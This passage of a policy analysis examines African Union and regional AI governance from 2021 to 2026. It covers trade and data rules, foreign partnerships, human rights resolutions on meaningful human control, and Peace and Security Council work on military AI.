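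Other governments face more basic problems, which senior officials from 12 African countries discussed at an OECD workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Many AI projects lack stable funding and technical staff once the pilot ends. Regulators have the legal powers to act but often cannot assess the risks of an AI system, and ministries divide the work without much coordination. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* also found that practitioners and students had limited awareness of national AI strategies and policies, even where these existed.

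### Regional blocs and the trade protocol

The regional economic communities are also developing AI policy. A draft AI strategy for the East African Community was before its ministers in November 2026, according to Whitehead (2026), in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*. COMESA, the common market for eastern and southern Africa, began consultations on national AI strategies in July, starting with Kenya and Zambia, and plans to cover all 21 member states, according to Whitehead (2026), in *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*. It is also drafting frameworks to help its members use AI safely and responsibly, according to Waitathu, in *Comesa member States moot harmonised AI framework*.

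Regional rules make sense for small countries, which can share regulators' expertise and offer companies a larger market. But the blocs' memberships overlap. Kenya belongs to both, so its officials may soon have to reconcile a national strategy, two regional texts and the continental strategy. COMESA says it wants to harmonise its members' policies, but that will help only if the blocs also harmonise with each other. The Commission is the natural body to coordinate this.

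The Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area could have more force than any of these strategies because it is a treaty. It affects AI mainly through data. Microsoft calls the protocol a key driver of better data governance and argues that the free trade area depends on secure data flows across borders. The company has an interest in such flows because it sells cloud services, but African start-ups in small markets need them too. The Peace and Security Council's April communiqué instead favoured policies that support keeping data local and making companies disclose their source code. Member states will have to decide how far they can combine such policies with cross-border data flows.

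### Foreign partners and sovereign AI

Two days after the February 2026 summit, Mataboge signed a memorandum of understanding with Google. It covers AI and cloud infrastructure, skills, research and centres of excellence, start-ups, and policy and governance. Google announced a training programme for African public officials, free access to its Gemini Pro and NotebookLM tools, and a plan to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030. The African Union (2026) gave no sum of money in its announcement.

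The Commission argues that the agreement goes beyond adopting foreign technology and builds Africa's "sovereign digital capacity". This claim has some merit, since Google can help with skills and infrastructure, two of the four gaps Mataboge named in Addis Ababa, and its tools now support Amharic. But officials and teachers who learn on Google's products will find it harder to switch to others later. The section on policy is more awkward, because Google has an interest in the rules it would help shape.

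Zawya's *Why no African country will be self-sufficient in AI* offers a sensible test for such agreements. It defines sovereignty as deliberately choosing one's dependencies, which means controlling who selects the systems a government uses, who can inspect and modify them, and who can switch providers. The Union addressed none of these points in its announcement. They would be good conditions for any contract that follows.

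Segun and colleagues are harsher about foreign technology companies in general and describe American and Chinese activity as "something of a digital land grab". They cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, Alibaba's cloud services in South Africa, and Microsoft's work with G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates. They also worry that Chinese surveillance law could require companies such as TikTok and DeepSeek to hand over users' data. African governments share some of these concerns. Since January 2025, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released draft policies that treat dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty.

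Having several suppliers at least gives governments room to bargain. *Africa's digital edge* (Bômont and Marangio, 2026), a brief for the EU's Institute for Security Studies, says that China, the US, South Korea and India are competing to shape Africa's digital markets, and that African governments want more suppliers and more of the value created locally. But a government that buys from both Google and Huawei and cannot move its data between them depends on two companies instead of one.

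European influence comes through law as well as money. In *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, published by the European think tank ECDPM on 25 November 2026, Okolo, Abiero and Musoni map data protection laws, data strategies and AI strategies across every African region. They find that progress is uneven and that governments pay too little attention to how far AI governance depends on data governance. They also trace the outside pressures on African policy: the reach of the EU's AI Act and data protection law beyond its borders, rivalry between the US and China, and the international summits on AI safety.

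The EU's AI Act can apply to a company in Lagos or Nairobi if people in the EU use the output of its system. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) examines this for South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, where existing laws may already require some of the same risk assessment and accountability. An exporter in one of these countries may therefore have to comply with the Act, while the African Union's own Strategy remains optional. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* recommends that African governments set their own agenda and adapt only the parts of EU law that suit them, a choice that exporters covered by the Act will not have.

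Okolo and colleagues conclude that governments have to work on data infrastructure, institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability at the same time. This is a problem for the Strategy's timetable, which puts governance frameworks first and core projects in 2028. Rules adopted years before the data systems and trained regulators are in place could go unenforced.

Donors pay for much of the ordinary work. French and British government bodies helped to fund the Nairobi workshop, and Germany backs an AI challenge for 20,000 people in the East African Community (Whitehead, 2026, *EAC and Germany Launch Second AI4EAC Challenge Targeting 20,000 East Africans*). The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the Union wants to draw on to carry out the Strategy, has had Canadian and Swedish support since 2022. The more immediate danger is that donors withdraw their funding, and the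 OECD already lists falling aid among the obstacles to carrying out AI strategies. Their funding does not in itself mean that they dictate policy.

*Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*, an article in Just Security, argues that African governments organise their AI policies around "development" and so fail to protect the people the policies should serve. This objection would stand even if Africans paid for everything, because African ownership of a system does not guarantee that citizens can challenge its decisions. Yilma and Wodajo likewise find that policymakers have put considerable emphasis on AI's opportunities.

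Some governments are nonetheless building their own technology. Egypt has developed Karnak, an Arabic language model that public bodies use to process documents and support services. Nigeria's Atlas covers the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. Nigeria concentrates on good data and on models for fields such as farming, health and law, because trying to match the largest foreign models would cost too much. The OECD thinks this kind of middle course, between buying everything and building everything, suits most African countries. It is also more realistic for the African Union, which has not yet set up its AI fund.

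## Human rights, military AI and Africa's voice in global talks, 2021 to 2026

Most of the Strategy concerns civilian uses of AI. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the Peace and Security Council, two other African Union bodies, have done more work on human control and the use of force. The human rights commission took up the subject three years before the Strategy existed.

### Human control as a human rights principle

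The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (the human rights commission) has 11 members and is based in Banjul, The Gambia. It interprets the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty, and considers complaints under it. It is separate from the African Union Commission in Addis Ababa.

In February 2021 the human rights commission adopted Resolution 473, its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021). It appealed to states to keep all AI with far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control, and said this should become a human rights principle. Meaningful human control means that people keep real power to decide what a system does, especially when it could use force. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to check them does not have that control. The resolution does not define the term or explain how to judge which consequences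 are far-reaching, so a government could not easily tell which of its systems the principle covers.

The principle came out of the debate on weapons. In 2015 the human rights commission said that machine autonomy in choosing human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control. In 2018 the African states told UN experts on autonomous weapons that giving up control to machines was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience". Resolution 473 applied the principle much more widely. In it, the human rights commission expressed concern about the use of AI in areas including policing, criminal justice, border control, elections and commercial decisions. It also urged states to make AI decisions understandable to the people they affect, and asked the African Union to develop a regional regulatory framework. The resolution does not bind states, and the Strategy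 that the Union endorsed in 2024 is not the framework the human rights commission requested.

The human rights commission also promised a study and released a draft for public comment in April 2025 (ICNL, 2025). ICNL, a group that works on the law affecting civil society, submitted joint comments with African digital rights organisations. Commissioners Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo led the work, according to *Have your say* by the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria. Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* traces the idea to the 2021 session, four years before the draft.

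The draft, *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), goes through the Charter right by right, from life and fair trial to work and health. It also covers the rights of peoples as a whole, such as self-determination, development and peace. Much of its introduction is about dependence on companies from outside Africa, which build most AI systems for other societies and languages and often take African data without proper consent. The draft also points out that a significant part of the population has basic needs that AI cannot meet, which the Strategy's enthusiasm for AI tends to obscure.

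There is no public sign that the human rights commission has adopted a final version of the AI study. The Alkamba Times reported that the commission adopted a major study on climate change at its session in April and May 2026, but did not name the AI study among the documents adopted.

Dersso has also put some of the same ideas to the United Nations. After the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI, the UN Secretary-General asked for views, and Dersso (2025) responded for the human rights commission in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point*. He starts from Article 23 of the Charter, which gives all peoples a right to national and international peace and security. He reasons that if peoples have a right to peace, a state must both refrain from aggression and ensure that its military AI does not contribute to conflict or injustice.

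Dersso concludes from this that users of military AI must distinguish civilians from fighters and keep harm proportionate. Human rights standards still apply when violence is too limited to count legally as armed conflict, which matters in Africa because a government might use such systems against rioters or bandits. Dersso also wants states to be open about developing and transferring military AI, and victims to get redress. The

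 subject extends to mining, because military AI depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earths, which Africa has in abundance and which armed groups already fight over. Rules that covered only attacks would miss the harm linked to mining these minerals.

### What the Strategy says about military AI

In the Strategy, the African Union Commission says AI can help peace and security, for example in resolving conflicts, but can also harm them. It warns about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, and about inaccurate predictions. For example, a government whose software wrongly forecasts that a neighbour is preparing for war might buy arms as a precaution. The neighbour might then arm in response, which would make the forecast look correct and could start an arms race even if neither country had autonomous weapons.

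As a remedy, the Commission proposed an expert group to assess AI's effects on peace and security. Amani Africa is a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Peace and Security Council. Its 2025 briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance*, treats this group as the advisory group that the Council asked for in June 2024. If so, the Commission and the Council avoided creating rival bodies.

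### June 2024: the first Council meeting on AI

The Peace and Security Council held its 1214th meeting, its first on AI, on 13 June 2024, the same day that the ICT ministers approved the Strategy. Abou-Zeid, who led the drafting of the Strategy, gave a presentation. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* has plenty of hopes for AI in mediation, early warning, cyber defence and the fight against disinformation. It also has a long list of work on rules:

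- a comprehensive study of what AI means for peace, security, stability, democracy and development in Africa;
- frameworks to oversee AI in military operations;
- a Common African Position on how international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, governs AI in armed conflict;
- a broader Common African Position on AI, peace, security, democracy and development;
- an Advisory Group to propose options for governing AI across the continent, including its military uses, with a report to the Council every six months.

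The Council made a special rapporteur of the Union's Commission on International Law responsible for the position on humanitarian law, and gave most of the other work to the African Union Commission. It also called for a Global Compact on AI and wanted the broader position quickly, because the UN Summit of the Future was three months away. This was ambitious, but in January 2024 the Council had adopted a Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace. The summit took place without a common position on AI.

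### The Advisory Group

The Commission's peace and security department issued terms of reference for the Advisory Group in February 2025, and the group first met on 6 March. Amani Africa lists the group's members as experts from Africa's five regions, officials from the Commission's peace and infrastructure departments, the UN's technology office and a network of think tanks. Samson Itodo of YIAGA Africa, a Nigerian civil society organisation, chairs the group. He had spoken at the Council's June 2024 meeting.

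According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, members serve a four-year term that the Commission can renew, and the Council's secretariat supports them. Their mandate covers AI in peacebuilding, democratic processes, cybersecurity and early warning, as well as misinformation and the ethics of military AI.

The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans, including the Common African Position. By April 2026 the Council had noted progress on a policy brief. The group may have reported to the Council in private, but it has little known output for a body that was supposed to report every six months.

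### March 2025: more requests

The Council's 1267th meeting, on 20 March 2025, was its first on AI at ministerial level. Youssouf (2025), in *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*, told the ministers that terrorist groups were already using AI, and that unchecked AI would amplify threats through disinformation, cyberattacks and "even autonomous weapons". Most of his speech, however, was about how governments could use AI to forecast conflicts, follow terrorists' money and map the grievances of warring parties for mediators. He wanted the Advisory Group to help states write strong regulations.

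Amani Africa reported that the Council then repeated its request for a Common African Position and also asked for an African Charter on AI with a section on peaceful use. It proposed a Watch Centre to track AI developments, a centre of excellence to assess threats, a Pan-African academy and an annual conclave to agree on Africa's position in global talks. It also wanted to raise awareness of the danger that armed groups would misuse military AI.

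Amani Africa's main criticism is that the Council added tasks without following up earlier ones. The ministers did not mention the comprehensive study, the frameworks for military AI or the six-monthly reports. They also did not acknowledge the Strategy, AUDA-NEPAD's white paper or the human rights commission's study. Amani Africa has an interest in that last omission, since Dersso is its founding director. The complaint is still fair, because an official drafting an African Charter on AI would need to know how it related to the Strategy, which was then eight months old.

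The most practical result came in November 2025, when the Union and the regional economic communities adopted a roadmap for using AI in early warning of conflicts at a workshop in Kigali, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Better warnings could save lives, but the risk of wrong predictions identified in the Strategy also applies to the Union's own use of AI. Governments may take a false alarm from the Union more seriously than one from a private analyst.

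On 9 March 2026 the AU Peace and Security Council also discussed AI at a meeting on women, peace and security. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1334 (2026)*, it asked the Commission to track AI threats to women through the early warning system and told the Advisory Group to include women's concerns in the Common African Position. It also urged states to cover deepfakes and online abuse in their national plans on women, peace and security. Whitehead (2026) reported in *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women* that the Union was still making that call at the start of November.

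### April 2026: sovereignty and human control

The AU Peace and Security Council's 1339th meeting, on 16 April 2026, was again at ministerial level. Its main idea, set out in *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*, is that Africa should shape and control its own AI and have sovereignty "in the entire AI ecosystem". Taken literally, this would include chips, data centres and the largest models. Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Amani Africa's briefing for the meeting, so sovereignty on that scale will remain an ambition for years to come.

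One of the more concrete policies the Council favours is data localisation, which means keeping data on servers inside a country or region. It can create business for local data centres and make the data harder for foreign authorities to reach. It also raises costs in small markets and can give a government's own security services easier access to the data.

Disclosing source code would let public experts search ordinary software for faults and backdoors. It would reveal much less about a modern AI model, whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set during training rather than the code that runs it. A regulator would learn more by testing the model. The Council's stated aim is "digital catchup", which suggests that it had industry in mind more than inspection.

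The Council also called for regulatory frameworks, or a charter, in line with humanitarian law and meaningful human control. That last phrase was not in the June 2024 communiqué, so the principle that the human rights commission promoted in 2021 has gained support. But the Council did not specify which military decisions a person must make, or how much time and information that person needs.

The study and the broader Common African Position were unfinished, and the Council asked the Commission to speed them up. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Council had adopted the position. Work on other subjects has also been delayed. The Council asked for a study on climate change and conflict in May 2018 and was still asking the Commission to finish it in March 2025. A delay that long would leave a study of military AI more out of date, because the technology changes much faster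 than the link between drought and conflict.

### From optimism to realism?

In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Amani Africa's June 2026 assessment, Dersso and Habu (2026) argue that the Council was at first optimistic about AI and became realistic at its April meeting. They still find too little attention to autonomous weapons and drones, and they fear that different parts of the Union will produce inconsistent policies. The table shows what happened to seven of the Council's requests. The entries for March 2025 rely on Amani Africa's account.

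| Request | June 2024 | March 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of AI, peace and democracy | New | No mention | Repeated, with a call for speed |
| Broad Common African Position | New | Repeated | Repeated, with a call for speed |
| Common African Position on humanitarian law | New | No mention | No mention |
| Frameworks for military AI | New | No mention | General AI frameworks only |
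| Reports to the Council | Every six months | "Regular" updates | "Periodic" reports |
| African Charter on AI | – | New | An option beside other frameworks |
| Watch Centre | – | New | No mention; Commission and Advisory Group to monitor AI |

The evidence for a turn to realism is mixed. Dersso and Habu support their reading of the June 2024 meeting with a hopeful line from the preamble of its communiqué, but the operative part of that communiqué made more specific requests on military AI than the April 2026 communiqué did. The Council did become more realistic about Africa's capacity. In April 2026 it listed the shortages of electricity, computing power, good data and expertise, a subject that Amani Africa had found inadequately covered the year before.

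They are right about weapons. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 communiqué mentions autonomous weapons or drones by name, although the Council expressed concern in April about the "potential weaponization of AI". Islamic State's West African branch has already used armed drones, as Dersso told the UN. Not all drones use AI, so rules on AI would cover only some of these attacks, which is a reason for the Council to say which ones it means. The position on humanitarian law would have been the natural place to do so, but there is no longer any public sign of it.

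The texts also support the worry about fragmentation. In April the Council welcomed the Strategy and asked states to carry it out faster, which answers part of Amani Africa's earlier criticism. But the April 2026 communiqué does not mention the Malabo Convention or use the words "human rights", which appear twice in the June 2024 communiqué. Dersso and Habu want a single framework for the whole Union, based on human rights standards and existing treaties. They also want the Council to examine facial recognition, job losses and the energy and water that data centres use.

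### The G20 and the United Nations

The African Union has been a full member of the G20, the group of major economies, since 2023. It prepares its G20 positions with its member states, which met for this purpose in April 2026, according to the African Union's *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa's 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026). The clearest result on AI is the AI for Africa Conference, first held in Cape Town in September 2025, during South Africa's G20 presidency. Amani Africa reported that the African Union Assembly decided in February 2026 to make the conference annual, after President Cyril Ramaphosa had briefed it on the G20 leaders' summit.

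This is a modest result for a seat among the world's largest economies, and it adds to a crowded calendar of meetings. The Strategy promises an annual conference on AI safety and security, Ethiopia and the Commission have their own policy dialogue, and the Peace and Security Council has proposed a forum and an annual conclave. One good conference with a draft text to negotiate would be more useful than all of these.

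The Union's role at the United Nations is mostly indirect. It has no seat on the UN's scientific panel on AI because the panel's 40 members serve as individuals. The Union can coordinate what its member states say at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. But its broad Common African Position was still unfinished that April, so its main agreed texts were the Strategy and the African Digital Compact, and neither is a negotiating position on military AI.

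The African Observatory on Responsible AI was more specific. Its submission to the Dialogue asked for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for a fund to build computing power in poorer countries. These are a research body's proposals, not the Union's. Kihaki writes in *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* that African leaders have also been taking their digital plans to the UN more often.

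The Union has said very little about the dangers of the most advanced AI beyond the Strategy's one line about existential risk. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 communiqué deals with people losing control of an AI system, or with AI that helps someone kill on a vast scale. Resolution 473 is a better starting point for African negotiators who want a position on loss of control. The human rights commission was concerned with threats to rights, but its demand for human control over all AI with far-reaching consequences plainly covers a system that nobody can stop.

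### Norms without infrastructure

In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) considers how much the Union can achieve in such talks when others own the technology. She draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three digital powers: the United States with its companies, China with state direction and industrial capacity, and the EU with its regulation. Spiniello accepts that this account explains why decisions in Washington, Beijing and Brussels have effects elsewhere, but objects that it makes other countries look like mere recipients. She argues that the Union can influence norms by settling shared priorities and coordinating positions before negotiations reach their final stages, though she does not claim that this would make it a fourth empire.

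African states have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, and their 2018 statement on autonomous weapons took a clear position on a technology that few of them made. The African Digital Compact was also ready in time for the UN negotiations of 2024. The Union might find allies in the BRICS countries, which include South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia. They are also trying to move the debate towards digital sovereignty and development, according to SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026).

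On military AI, though, the Union has so far failed to reach the early agreement that Spiniello's argument requires. The difficulty may be political as much as administrative. The Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 185* finds that African common positions hold best on symbolic and governance questions, and weaken when governments' security, alliances or material interests are at stake. Military AI involves all three. A government that relies on imported drones to fight insurgents may support human control in principle but resist a rule that limits what it can buy.

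Even an agreed norm needs a way to make companies and armies follow it. Spiniello herself notes that purchasing, technical standards and the cost of changing suppliers help determine which rules have effects abroad. African governments could require human control in their own contracts without waiting for agreement in Geneva. The minerals that Dersso wants military AI rules to cover might give these governments more bargaining power, but only if the countries that mine them act together, and each has an interest in keeping its own buyers.
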